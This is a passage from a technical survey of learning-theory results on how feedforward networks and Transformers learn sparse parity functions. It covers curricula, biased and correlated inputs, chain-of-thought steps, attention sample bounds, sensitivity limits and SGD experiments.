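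The network has one hidden layer. The hidden weights train only on the easy examples, and the output weights then train on all the data. For a fixed k, this takes about n steps, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a loss that subtracts the average label from each label. With an ordinary loss, the first gradient would depend on the average of y·xⱼ instead of the covariance of y and xⱼ. For μ = 0.5 and k = 4, that average is 0.125 on relevant coordinates and 0.031 on the others, so every weight would move.

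Without the curriculum, the same kind of network needs at least about n² steps if k is at least 6 and ρ is below about n^(−4). This lower bound covers fully connected networks of any depth with about n weights, trained by SGD with added noise. Its conditions are extreme. For n = 100, it requires that fewer than about one example in 100 million be biased and that each batch contain about 10^16 examples. The theorem also counts only training steps, so it leaves out the number of examples one must search to collect the easy ones, which grows like 1/ρ.

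In experiments closer to practice, Abbe and colleagues jointly trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers, using squared error, on the parity of five bits among 100. Of the values of ρ they tried, the curriculum saved the most examples at 1%. At 50%, it increased the number of training steps. With μ = 0.98 and the curriculum, 100,000 examples were enough for every parity size they tested, which fits the slow decline in the table above.

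Other targets benefited less. For x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₆⋯x₁₁, the curriculum helped the network learn the first term but not the second. For ½(x₁x₂ + x₁⋯x₆), it hardly helped. Abbe and colleagues suggest that the method mainly speeds up learning of the term with the fewest coordinates. In the second example that term is x₁x₂, which is already fairly easy to find.

### Random biases

Input coordinates don't usually all have the same convenient bias. In *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) let each coordinate have its own mean μᵢ, drawn at random between −η and η. They consider all k-sparse functions, not just parities.

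Random biases help because they almost always make the label correlate with each relevant coordinate. The covariance of the label with xⱼ is 1 − μⱼ² times an average over the other coordinates of half the difference between the function's values at xⱼ = +1 and xⱼ = −1. This average is a polynomial in the biases of the other relevant coordinates. If xⱼ is relevant, the polynomial isn't identically zero, so random biases almost never make it vanish. For a parity, it is the product of the other k − 1 biases.

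Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the biases, a network with one hidden layer can learn any given k-sparse function from about n² examples when k and η are fixed. The exponent no longer depends on the leap. The proof again applies to a network trained one layer at a time, with a covariance loss for the first step. In their simulation, they instead trained both layers together with squared error on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆. As η rose from 0 to 0.5, the plateaus in the training curve disappeared, and training time grew more slowly with n.

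For any fixed set of biases, some functions remain hard. One is the product of xᵢ − μᵢ over the relevant coordinates, which has zero covariance with each individual coordinate when k is at least 2. Such functions are rare in the sense that they have to match the biases exactly, and a small change in the biases removes the obstacle.

The constants still grow quickly with k. With η = 0.5, a typical covariance is about 0.006 for a parity of four bits and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a parity of ten, so detecting the ten-bit parity takes on the order of 10^13 examples. If η shrinks as n grows, the worst case eventually returns to the rate for uniform inputs, about n^(k−1).

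The same idea works for Gaussian inputs. Shifting t by μ in the earlier target t³ − 3t adds the linear term it lacked, 3μ²t, along with a quadratic term and a constant. For a broad class of targets that depend on one direction, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that about n·(ln n)² examples are enough if the learner knows the function but not the direction. Their algorithm needs both shifted and unshifted inputs and trains on the shifted ones first.

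Unequal frequencies are common in real data. Most words are absent from most documents, and few yes-or-no measurements split exactly in half. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that natural randomness of this kind may explain some of the success of gradient methods. That is plausible for functions of a few coordinates, but their theorem also requires the coordinates to be independent, which words and pixels are not. Without independence, an irrelevant coordinate can correlate with the label because it correlates with a relevant one.

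### Correlated examples

A random walk starts from a random input and repeatedly flips one randomly chosen bit, sometimes leaving the input unchanged instead. It therefore produces many pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit, which independent examples almost never do. If the label changes between two consecutive examples, the bit that flipped must be relevant.

For a parity, every flip of a relevant bit changes the label, so the learner only has to wait until each relevant bit has flipped once. With four relevant bits among 100, this takes an average of 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 208 flips. With k relevant bits among n, it takes on the order of n·log k flips. The method would also tolerate random label errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, the observed label changes on 82% of relevant flips and 18% of irrelevant ones, so the learner can soon tell relevant bits from irrelevant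 ones by observing repeated flips.

It is less obvious that gradient descent would use this information. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, proved in May 2026 that it can. Their network has one hidden layer of units max(t, 0), and the walk pauses half the time. For the first training step, they use a temporal-difference loss, which compares the change in the label between consecutive examples with the change in the network's output:

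½(Δy − Δŷ)²

The hidden weights start at zero, so Δŷ is zero and the gradient on weight j is proportional to the sum of Δy·Δxⱼ over the batch. If xⱼ is irrelevant, every term in the sum is zero, because Δy is zero when xⱼ flips and Δxⱼ is zero otherwise, so the weight doesn't change. If xⱼ belongs to a parity, each flip contributes +4 or −4 with equal probability. The sum then has mean zero but is typically far from zero in a given batch. Training picks out the relevant coordinates by the size of these fluctuations, although no coordinate correlates with the label on average.

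After this step, all the hidden units have the same weights, so each computes the same weighted sum of the relevant bits. Some weights would make the function impossible to represent. For example, if two bits had equal weights, the sum would be the same whichever of them was −1. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that such coincidences are rare. Training then fits the output weights using ordinary squared error with a penalty on their size, still on examples from the walk.

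For fixed k, the number of examples grows like n, up to logarithmic factors, and the resulting error on uniform inputs is small. The constants depend exponentially on k and also on the smallest influence of any relevant coordinate, since a coordinate that rarely changes the label when it flips takes longer to detect. The theorem is far from a practical guarantee. If the failure probability is of order ε and the target error is δ, the second stage takes on the order of n/(ε^18·δ³) steps. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10^21·n steps, before constant factors.

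Cornacchia and colleagues also prove that training with an ordinary loss, which scores each example separately, benefits little from the walk when the batches are very large. A large batch averages over many positions of the walk, so it is much like a batch of independent examples. The result rules out learning parities in about n steps only if k is at least 7 and batches contain more than n⁷ examples.

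Ordinary squared error can also work when batches are small. In a simulation with the parity of five bits among 50, networks trained with it on one example per step learned from the walk, sometimes faster than with the temporal-difference loss. Networks trained for the same length of time on independent examples learned nothing significant. The temporal-difference loss may therefore matter more to the proof than to training.

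Video frames and sensor readings also change gradually, but usually in many coordinates at once. If 20 bits flip between two examples, a change of label shows only that at least one of the 20 is relevant. Practitioners also commonly shuffle training data, which separates the consecutive examples that carry this information. Cornacchia and colleagues leave open the case of walks that change several bits at a time.

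### Intermediate answers

Suppose the inputs are again uniform and independent, and the label is the product of four bits among 100. With only the final label, the relevant set is one of 3,921,225 possibilities. If the data also include the product of the first two relevant bits and the product of the first three, the learner can search in stages. The first pair is one of 4,950, the third bit is one of the remaining 98, and the fourth is one of the remaining 97, for a total of 5,145 candidates. Each step combines only two values, the previous product and one new bit.

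The staircase functions offered similar help within a single label, whereas here each partial product is a separate answer. The difficulty depends on how many new bits each answer adds to the previous one. With 20 relevant bits among 100 and every partial product shown, including the first bit alone, the learner has only 1,810 candidates to check. If the only intermediate answer is the halfway product, the learner first has to find 10 bits among the 100, with about 1.7 × 10^13 possibilities.

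In training data for language models, such steps can take the form of a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer before stating it. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) places the running parities after the input bits and trains a simplified one-layer Transformer to predict each parity from what precedes it. Once the previous parity is fixed, the next one equals a single input bit or its opposite. Some hidden units respond to only one value of the previous parity, and on the examples that activate them, the next parity correlates strongly with that input bit. This correlation increases the attention weight on the bit's position until, by the end of training, it receives nearly all the attention.

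They prove that about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Without the steps, the same type of network needs 2^Ω(k) examples, although suitable weights exist. The lower bound comes from limited memory and assumes that training makes a fixed number of passes through the data and that the weights can store less than roughly n·k bits, so it doesn't cover larger networks. Both the theorem on learning with the steps and the proof that suitable weights exist require k to lie between about n/(log n)⁵ and n/(log n)⁴. With natural logarithms, no k qualifies for n = 1,000, and for n = 1,000,000 the range is roughly 2 to 27.

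In experiments with standard Transformers, including the intermediate steps in the data makes a large difference at smaller sizes. For n = 100, a model with one layer and one attention head learned parities of 20 to 100 bits with the steps. Without them, it failed within 10 million examples once k reached 4. Repeating the data helps when the steps are missing. For six bits among 20, nearly every model that Wen and colleagues tried learned without steps after 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, while five passes were enough with steps. That problem has only 38,760 candidate sets, so success without steps doesn't conflict with the query bounds.

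Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arrange the steps of computing parity as a tree. For four bits, the model first computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, then multiplies the results. At each step, attention averages two values, and a fixed function turns the average into their product, mapping ±1 to +1 (the values agree) and 0 to −1 (they differ). Training only has to find the right pair for each step.

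Starting from uniform attention, one gradient step on slightly more than n² examples is enough to learn the parity. This result uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts. Without teacher forcing, early mistakes corrupt all later steps. Kim and Suzuki prevent this with a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce useful output. The model then learns one level of the tree per update, so a parity of 32 bits takes five updates. In their simulations with 64 input bits, the models trained with teacher forcing or with the filter succeeded, while a model trained on its own steps without the filter failed.

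Their lower bound for training without intermediate answers is weaker than this contrast suggests. It assumes that k is proportional to n and that an adversary chooses small errors in the gradients. With exponentially many examples, it rules out learning in any polynomial number of training steps. With n^12 examples, it shows only that learning takes more than about n^(1/4) training steps, which is about three when n = 100.

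Both theorems concern an unknown subset of the bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a one-layer Transformer trained with a chain of thought can compute the parity of a whole string. Every position counts in that task, so the model doesn't have to find which bits matter.

A model trained this way still has to write out the steps each time it answers. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues prove in *Learning through Internalization* (2026) that it can later learn to answer without them. Training begins with all the running parities and then removes them one at a time, starting with the earliest. Once the model can predict the first relevant bit, it has to predict the product of the first two directly, then of the first three, and so on. Each stage adds one coordinate to what the weights already contain. At the end, the model computes the whole parity in a single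 step on every input.

The proof assumes a one-layer Transformer with simplified attention and a built-in function that returns the parity of a sum, so training only has to learn which positions to add. Each stage needs on the order of n³·log n examples, or several million for n = 100. In experiments on related counting tasks, where the model also had to learn the operation, removing the intermediate steps often lowered accuracy on inputs from a different distribution.

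Tsilivis and colleagues also tried the idea on a feedforward network, with 12 relevant bits among 25 and 10% of the final labels wrong. They supplied the partial parities as extra inputs and gradually replaced them with zeros. The network learned to predict the parity from the original bits alone, whereas direct training failed. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked. Such a mixture is closer to ordinary text, in which some explanations are long and others short. However, the partial parities contained no errors.

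Worked solutions are common in real training data. Wen and colleagues looked for the same kind of sparsity in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A pretrained language model's attention was more concentrated when the text included the reasoning than when the answer came straight after the question. This is weak evidence, because their measure takes the most concentrated position in each text, and texts that include reasoning are longer and so have more positions.

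Only someone who knows which coordinates belong to a hidden parity can write out its running products, so providing these steps spares the learner the search for those coordinates. Even the version without teacher forcing checks each step against the correct value. None of these theorems covers a model that receives only final answers and must find useful steps itself.

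## Theorems on Transformers: what attention represents and learns cheaply

A feedforward network has separate weights for every input coordinate, whereas an attention layer applies the same weights at every position, so the same layer can process 100 bits or 100,000. Sharing weights limits how many different functions the layer can compute, so fewer examples are enough to choose between them, although it does not show which positions matter.

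### A sample bound that grows like log n

Each item in the input, or token, enters the layer as a vector of D numbers. For binary inputs, this is usually the sum of a vector for the position and a vector for the bit. An attention head computes scores z₁, …, zₙ by comparing a query vector with each token. A formula called softmax turns these scores into weights, giving token t the weight e^(z_t)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). The head then multiplies the weighted average of the token vectors by another matrix.

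*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022) proves that the sample complexity of a self-attention layer grows only logarithmically with the context length n if the norms of its weight matrices, which measure their size, stay below fixed limits.

The proof extends the counting bound for finite sets of candidates. A layer with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so the proof counts them approximately. For m inputs and an accuracy ε, the covering number is the size of the smallest set of functions in the class such that every function in the class is within ε of some member of the set on all m inputs. Its logarithm replaces ln|H| in the bound. If that logarithm is at most A/ε², with high probability the training and test errors differ by at most √(A/m), up to constants and logarithmic factors, for every function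 in the class at once.

The main difficulty is that small errors in a head's n scores might add up, but softmax limits their total effect on the attention weights. Raising the score zⱼ by a small amount δ changes its own weight pⱼ by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)δ and every other weight pᵢ by −pᵢpⱼδ. The absolute values of these n² rates of change add up to 2·Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than 2. So if the largest error in any score is δ, the attention weights are off by at most 2δ in total, however many tokens there are. With 10,000 tokens and an error of up to 0.01 in each score, the total is at most 0.02.

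A good cover therefore has to approximate the score of every token in every example, which makes mn points. Each score is a linear function of its token. For linear functions with bounded norms, the logarithm of the covering number on N points grows only like log N. Setting N = mn gives a bound of the form

ln(covering number) ≲ D²·V²·(1 + Q^(2/3))³·ln(mn)/ε²

when the tokens have length at most 1. Here Q limits the norm of the matrix that produces the scores, and V limits the norms of the matrix applied to the average. With 1,000 examples, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises ln(mn) from 13.8 to 20.7, so the bound rises by only half.

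Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, removed even the logarithm, proving a bound with no explicit dependence on the context length n. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) gives further bounds of this kind for networks with several layers. The context length can still affect these bounds through the norms and the token dimension D, both of which may have to grow with n for the layer to single out a position. The bounds are therefore consistent with the earlier argument that any learner needs at least log₂ n examples to find one relevant bit among n.

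### Selecting positions and computing on them

A small class of functions is useful only if it contains the functions we want to learn. Edelman and colleagues construct weights to show that this class contains sparse functions. They give the positions nearly orthogonal vectors, so D needs to grow only like log n. The query is a multiple of the sum of the k relevant position vectors, which gives those positions a high score and the rest a score near zero. The head then outputs roughly the average of the k relevant bits.

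For three ±1 bits, that average is 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, depending on how many are −1. A small feedforward network can map these four values to +1, +1, −1, −1 to compute the majority, or to +1, −1, +1, −1 to compute the parity. One head is enough for every symmetric function, because the average determines how many of the relevant bits are +1.

The average isn't enough for a function such as "x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1", because swapping the two bits changes the answer but not the average. For arbitrary functions, the construction uses k heads, each of which attends to one relevant position, and a feedforward network that stores the answer for each of the 2^k settings. (One head is enough if each bit that is on appears as its own distinctive token and each bit that is off contributes nothing, because the average then reveals which tokens are present.)

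| Function of k relevant bits | Heads | Hidden units in the two feedforward layers | Feedforward norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, such as majority or parity | 1 | 4(k + 1) and 2(k + 1) | polynomial in k |
| Arbitrary | k | 4k·2^k and 2·2^k | 2^k times a polynomial in k |

In both cases, the query matrix needs a norm of order log(nk), and the other attention matrices need norms of at most order k. The factor 2^k comes from the number of hidden units, because the individual weights stay moderate. With ten relevant bits, an arbitrary function needs 40,960 and 2,048 hidden units, while a symmetric one needs 44 and 22.

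Edelman and colleagues call this mechanism sparse variable creation. The layer creates a variable that depends on only a few positions in a long input, and later layers can combine such variables. By this measure, parity is no harder than majority, so the theorem can't explain why parity takes so much longer to train.

### How large the scores must be

Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so thousands of irrelevant tokens can together outweigh three relevant ones. Suppose that the k relevant tokens all have score R and the others all have score 0. The relevant tokens then receive a total weight of

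k·e^R / (k·e^R + n − k)

For this to be 99%, k·e^R must be 99 times n − k, so R = ln(99(n − k)/k).

| Tokens | Weight on 3 relevant tokens if all scores are equal | Score gap needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 17.3 |

Every tenfold increase in length adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the required gap, which is why the query matrix needs a norm of order log n. A head with a fixed gap becomes less focused as the input gets longer. With a gap of 12.7, it puts 99% of its weight on the three tokens when n is 10,000, but only about 50% when n is a million.

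A feedforward layer can work with less than 99%. The gap only has to exceed ln(n − k), which is 9.2 for 10,000 tokens, for the layer to read off the number of relevant +1s correctly whatever the irrelevant bits are. On random inputs the irrelevant bits mostly cancel, so a gap of about 5.7 gives the right count more than 99% of the time.

When the two halves of the theorem are combined, the bound can grow faster with n than its ln(mn) factor alone. In the construction, Q and D both grow like log n, and the bound contains roughly the square of each, so the total can grow like (log n)⁵. This is eventually far slower than n, but for a million tokens (ln n)⁵ is still about 500,000, or about half of n.

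The absolute numbers are also very large. With 10,000 tokens, D = 500, Q = 12.7 and V = 1, keeping the gap between training and test error below 5% takes about a trillion examples, even if all the hidden constants equal 1. The counting bound for three relevant bits among 10,000 gives 720 examples. Edelman and colleagues say they tried to optimise only the dependence on context length and expect the rest can be improved.

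Two common design choices, learned position vectors and multiple layers, weaken the guarantee further. If a Transformer learns its position vectors during training, the bound can grow linearly with n. In the explicit formula, a layer whose norms all equal 1 can magnify the errors of earlier layers fivefold, so the bound for 12 such layers requires more than 10^15 times as many examples as the bound for one.

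The theorem also assumes that training has produced a network with small norms and a low training error. It guarantees a low test error for such a network but doesn't show that gradient descent finds one. For a sparse parity, the statistical query bound applies to Transformers as well as feedforward networks, because both learn from averaged gradients.

### Why parities of long inputs are fragile

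When the number of relevant bits grows with the input length n, even representing the function becomes difficult. If the attention scores stay bounded as n grows, no token can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention. Flipping one bit then changes the attention-weighted average by only about 1/n, even though it always flips the sign of the parity of all n bits.

A Transformer can amplify such small differences through layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries differ by only about 0.001, this multiplies the differences by about 1,000. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define a network's blowup on an input as, roughly, the product over its layers of the largest such multiplier. They prove that

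C · (average squared blowup) ≥ A/√(n·log n) − h/n

where A is the average sensitivity, h is the number of heads, and C depends on the sizes of the weights. A network that computes a sensitive function must therefore have large weights, a large blowup, or both.

For n = 10,000, the first term on the right is about 33 for the parity of all the bits, 0.26 for their majority and 0.01 for the parity of three of them. Only the value for the parity of all the bits grows with n. The first layer's scores don't count towards C, so a head in that layer can still raise its scores in proportion to log n to pick out a few positions.

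A large blowup makes a network fragile, because it requires some vector's entries to be almost equal, and a small random change to the weights usually makes them differ more. The changed network then has a much lower average sensitivity. It can't even approximate parity, because the square of its correlation with the parity of all n bits is at most its average sensitivity divided by n, and this bound tends to zero as n grows.

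Hahn and Rofin's main theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small fixed distance in a random direction. For networks with ±1 outputs, as inputs get longer and the distance then shrinks to zero, this change stays at or above the limit of A/n, minus a term that is tiny when D is large. For parity, A/n is 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. At any single input length, a small enough change to the weights still does little harm, but no fixed size of change is small enough for every length.

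This theorem helps explain why Transformers have trouble computing parity on inputs longer than those they trained on: even a tiny deviation from the exact solution causes errors once the input is long enough. It also implies that highly sensitive functions occupy little of the weight space, so randomly chosen weights rarely produce one.

The theorem places no such restriction on sparse functions, because if k stays fixed as n grows, the average sensitivity is at most k and A/n tends to zero. Training on the parity of three bits among thousands is therefore slow for a different reason, which is that the network has to search for the three positions.

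To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. In the successful runs, sharpness (how much small weight changes alter the output) rose steadily with input length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell. When the network instead produced the running parities one at a time, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step depends on only two values.

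These experiments support the link between sensitivity and sharpness, but the claim that sharpness makes training difficult is partly an inference. The theorem describes networks near a solution in the limit of long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin note that it does not cover the path training takes. It also applies only to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, not to the decoders most language models use.

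### Constructions that do compute parity

Hahn and Rofin discuss a transformer that Chiang and Cholak built by hand in 2022 to compute parity, which uses layer normalisation to handle inputs of every length. Chiang and Cholak found that small changes to one of its parameters greatly increased the error, and that training did not reach such a solution. Both findings fit the theorem, which allows only isolated solutions.

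The size a network needs also depends on which parts it has. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) studied a single attention layer with no feedforward part. The layer adds up its heads' outputs and answers according to the sign of the total. They proved that computing the parity of k bits takes exactly k heads, even with unlimited token dimension and numerical precision.

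Two bits and one head show why. The head's output is a ratio whose denominator, the sum of the unnormalised attention weights, is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. The numerator is a constant plus one term for each token, and each term depends on a single bit. It therefore has the form F(x₁, x₂) = c + g(x₁) + h(x₂), and

F(+,+) + F(−,−) = F(+,−) + F(−,+)

To compute parity, both values on the left would have to be at least zero and both values on the right negative, which is impossible.

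The general proof multiplies the sum of k such ratios by all k denominators. Each term in the result is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. If the input has k + 1 bits, there is at least one bit that a given term doesn't depend on. The proof then adds up the terms over all inputs, with a plus sign where the parity is +1 and a minus sign where it is −1. Flipping the bit that a term doesn't depend on reverses the sign without changing the term, so the total is zero. The total would be positive if the network computed parity correctly, so the network can't compute the parity of k + 1 bits.

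With k heads, a suitable construction exists. It arranges for head j to have the denominator c + j, where c is the number of bits that are −1. For two bits, the heads can add up to

8 + 30/(c + 1) − 70/(c + 2)

which equals 3, −1/3 and 1/2 for c = 0, 1 and 2. The signs alternate, as parity requires. At c = 1 the large terms almost cancel (23 against 23⅓), so an error of 2% in the last one would give the wrong answer.

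Edelman and colleagues need only one head because their feedforward network makes the signs alternate. Without a feedforward network, a parity of k bits hidden among irrelevant bits still requires at least k heads, since fixing the irrelevant bits leaves an ordinary k-bit parity. Three relevant bits therefore require either three heads or one head with a few hidden units, and both networks are small.

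Transformers need more resources when every bit is relevant. Rajaraman and colleagues cite two other results from 2026 on this case. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that no fixed one-layer Transformer, even with a feedforward part, computes parity at every input length. Hsu considered layers that feed the attention output into a ratio of polynomials, and proved that the number of heads times the ratio's degree must be at least n/4 for n input bits. A single head reading 1,000 bits would therefore need a degree of at least 250. Constructions with a fixed number of heads avoid these limits by adding layers or letting the rest of the network grow with the input.

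Some functions are much harder than parity for attention alone. Rajaraman and colleagues show that 2^k heads are enough for any function of k bits, and that almost all such functions need at least on the order of 2^k/k² heads. This is close to the exponential size of the feedforward construction, because an arbitrary function still requires something like a table with 2^k rows.

### Comparing attention with feedforward networks

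Attention has its clearest statistical advantage when the relevant positions change from one input to the next. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) studies tasks in which each output depends on k tokens. A one-layer Transformer with at least k heads can learn these tasks from a number of examples that hardly depends on n. Feedforward networks of any size need at least on the order of n·D examples, even for a simpler version in which all positions share the same output. Recurrent networks, which read the tokens one at a time, need a number of examples that grows like some power of n for the full task, but only like a power of log n for the simpler version.

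*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find the right attention weights for a similar task. The input consists of n random Gaussian vectors and a list of k positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions. The list is part of the input and differs between examples, so the network must learn to look up the listed positions rather than discover a hidden set.

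Wang and colleagues train a one-layer Transformer from zero weights, using exact averages over all possible inputs. They show that, in the matrix that produces the scores, the part that encodes positions stays a multiple of the identity. Training therefore reduces to the growth of two numbers, one of which is the score gap between listed and unlisted positions. The error falls to any desired level in a number of steps polynomial in n and D, and a width of only about D + k·log n is enough.

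They also prove that a feedforward network whose first layer has fewer than n·D units can't represent the task exactly. But their lower bound on its error is only (n − k)/(nk(n − 1)). For n = 200, k = 3 and D = 5, this is about 0.0017, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.67. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a narrower network that captures 99.9% of the target's squared size. "Cannot" in the title means that a narrower network can't make the error arbitrarily small.

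In simulations with those values, the Transformer learned the task from fresh batches of 256 examples. When Wang and colleagues drew new random position vectors at every step, the trained network also worked on inputs of 250 to 400 tokens. With fixed position vectors, the error on longer inputs stayed above zero. The theory covers this extension to longer inputs but gives no bound on the number of training examples.

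*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies a task where the label is minus the product of two of the n input bits, whose positions are unknown. The model has two heads, each of which computes its scores from fixed random position vectors and a trainable query vector. The output is minus the product of the two heads' averages, so the right formula is built in and training only has to find the two positions.

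At the start, each head gives every bit a weight of about 1/n, so the product of the two averages has a weight of about 2/n² on the correct pair. This produces a gradient of order 1/n² on the scores of the two relevant positions and a much smaller one on the others. With exact averages, a single very large step amplifies this difference enough to move nearly all the attention to the relevant positions. The two query vectors start as exact opposites, so each head settles on a different bit.

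The position and query vectors need about (log n)⁴ entries, so the number of trainable weights grows more slowly than n. In a fully connected first layer, it grows at least as fast as n, because each input coordinate needs at least one weight. But this difference comes from sharing weights across positions and is little evidence of how hard the search is. With natural logarithms, (log n)⁴ is also larger than n until n reaches about 5,500.

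The theorem shows no saving in examples. It requires p·n⁴ examples, where p is the number of entries per query vector, or about 2 × 10^15 for n = 1,000, although there are only 499,500 possible pairs. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that feedforward networks provably learn the same task from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. They attribute the larger number to their proof technique. In their experiments, 40,000 examples were enough for inputs of up to 512 bits, with at most 100 entries per query vector.

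The theorem in its current form covers two attention heads and parities of two relevant bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar say that it does not extend easily to more than two relevant bits, because more heads would be needed and the opposite starting vectors would no longer separate them. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, describes the result more broadly, as showing that a single attention head can find the k relevant coordinates of a parity when a feedforward network with the same number of parameters can't.

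For larger k, a general obstacle is that attention layers can themselves encode parities, as Chen and Li (2024) show in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*. Learning from statistical queries can take n^Ω(h) queries for a layer with h heads and n input coordinates in total, unless the answers are extremely precise. Gaussian elimination would still solve the cases used in their proof. They also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn attention layers when the number of heads may grow polynomially.

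## Controlled experiments on feedforward networks

Most theorems on gradient descent apply to modified training procedures, such as those that use enormous batches or train one layer at a time. Experiments can test ordinary training, as Barak and colleagues did with sparse parities.

### Small parities and ordinary SGD

They trained 15 kinds of network. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either max(t, 0) or t^k as the activation. Eight had a single hidden unit whose activation oscillates, such as a sine wave. The last multiplied together k weighted sums of the inputs. They tried each network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits, using 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three ways of drawing the starting weights, for a total of 13,365 combinations.

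Every combination passed the test, which required at least 5 of 25 runs to reach 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. A 20% success rate is a lenient requirement, but runs rarely failed once the batches were large enough. A small Transformer and networks with just k hidden units also passed, but only with batches of 16 or more.

These problems are small enough to solve by brute force in a fraction of a second, since there are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits among 30. The experiments matter because they show general-purpose training succeeding where theory doesn't yet guarantee it. Barak and colleagues' theorem for max(t, 0) networks requires batches of order n^k, which is 810,000 examples for four bits among 30. Their successful runs with one example per step used at most 100,000 examples in total.

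Some of the networks can't learn parities of an odd number of bits without the constant bⱼ in each hidden unit. Without it, the derivative of max(t, 0) depends only on the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, which flips when every input flips. This symmetry gives the derivative zero Fourier weight on every pair of bits, and the first gradient for a three-bit parity depends on exactly those weights. A non-zero constant breaks the symmetry.

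A network with 100 hidden units learned the parity of three bits out of 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, the label's correlation with the true parity is only 0.02, so estimating a gradient as accurately as with clean labels takes about 2,500 times as many examples. The network therefore cannot be imitating Gaussian elimination, which would fail with this much noise.

### A long plateau, then a sudden drop

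In almost all the runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over a separate block of the input that contains one relevant bit. With four blocks of 1,000 bits and exact gradients, more than 99% of the training time passes before accuracy reaches 51%.

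One reason is that each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others, as in the first-gradient calculation. Another is that accuracy is a poor measure of partial success. Suppose the sign of each weighted sum matches its relevant bit 69% of the time, independently of the others, which is a correlation of 0.38. The product of the four signs then has a correlation of 0.38⁴, or about 0.02, with the product of the bits, so it is right about 51% of the time.

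From the outside, such a training curve looks like a random search that eventually gets lucky. Several of Barak and colleagues' tests count against this explanation:

- If every step had the same small chance of success, about 6,900 of a million runs would finish within the first 1% of the median time. In a million runs, they saw no successes near the start.
- Runs that shared starting weights but saw different random examples took similar amounts of time. Changing the starting weights made much more difference.
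- A random search would speed up in proportion to the number of hidden units searching. For three relevant bits among 30, 40 or 50, they varied the width from one unit to three million, and beyond a certain width the median time stopped improving. The extra units mostly prevented unusually slow runs.

They also found a quantity that changes steadily during the plateau, the largest distance any hidden weight has moved since the start of training. Noise moves every weight in a random walk, but the weight on a relevant bit also drifts steadily in one direction. If the drift per step is a hundredth of the random movement per step, the drift overtakes the random walk after about 10,000 steps. The measure distinguished a network that was learning a parity from one training on pure noise while both networks' error was still flat. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant.

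In wide networks with activation t^k, trained with large batches, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. Barak and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

They also tested whether layers have to learn together. With the activation t², a single hidden layer can only compute functions of degree 2, which have zero correlation with a four-bit parity. Training the first layer by itself to predict the label therefore gives an average gradient of exactly zero. When they trained two hidden layers together, with two units in the first and one in the second, the second layer changed the gradient that reached the first. All ten runs learned the parity within 20,000 steps for each input length they tried.

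On short inputs, training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent increased on longer inputs, so a curve fitted to 10, 20 and 30 bits would underestimate the training time for larger n. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during training, so that later gradients no longer reinforce the signal present at the start. They also kept the learning rate constant within each run, whereas the earlier calculation for online SGD requires smaller steps as n grows. The experiments therefore show that ordinary networks can learn small parities, but not how quickly training time grows for large ones.

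### Training on a fixed dataset

Most of Barak and colleagues' runs used online SGD, so training longer also meant seeing more data. In *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks on fixed datasets to separate the effects of training time and data. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units, and the inputs had 50 to 300 bits, of which three or four were relevant. A run succeeded if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

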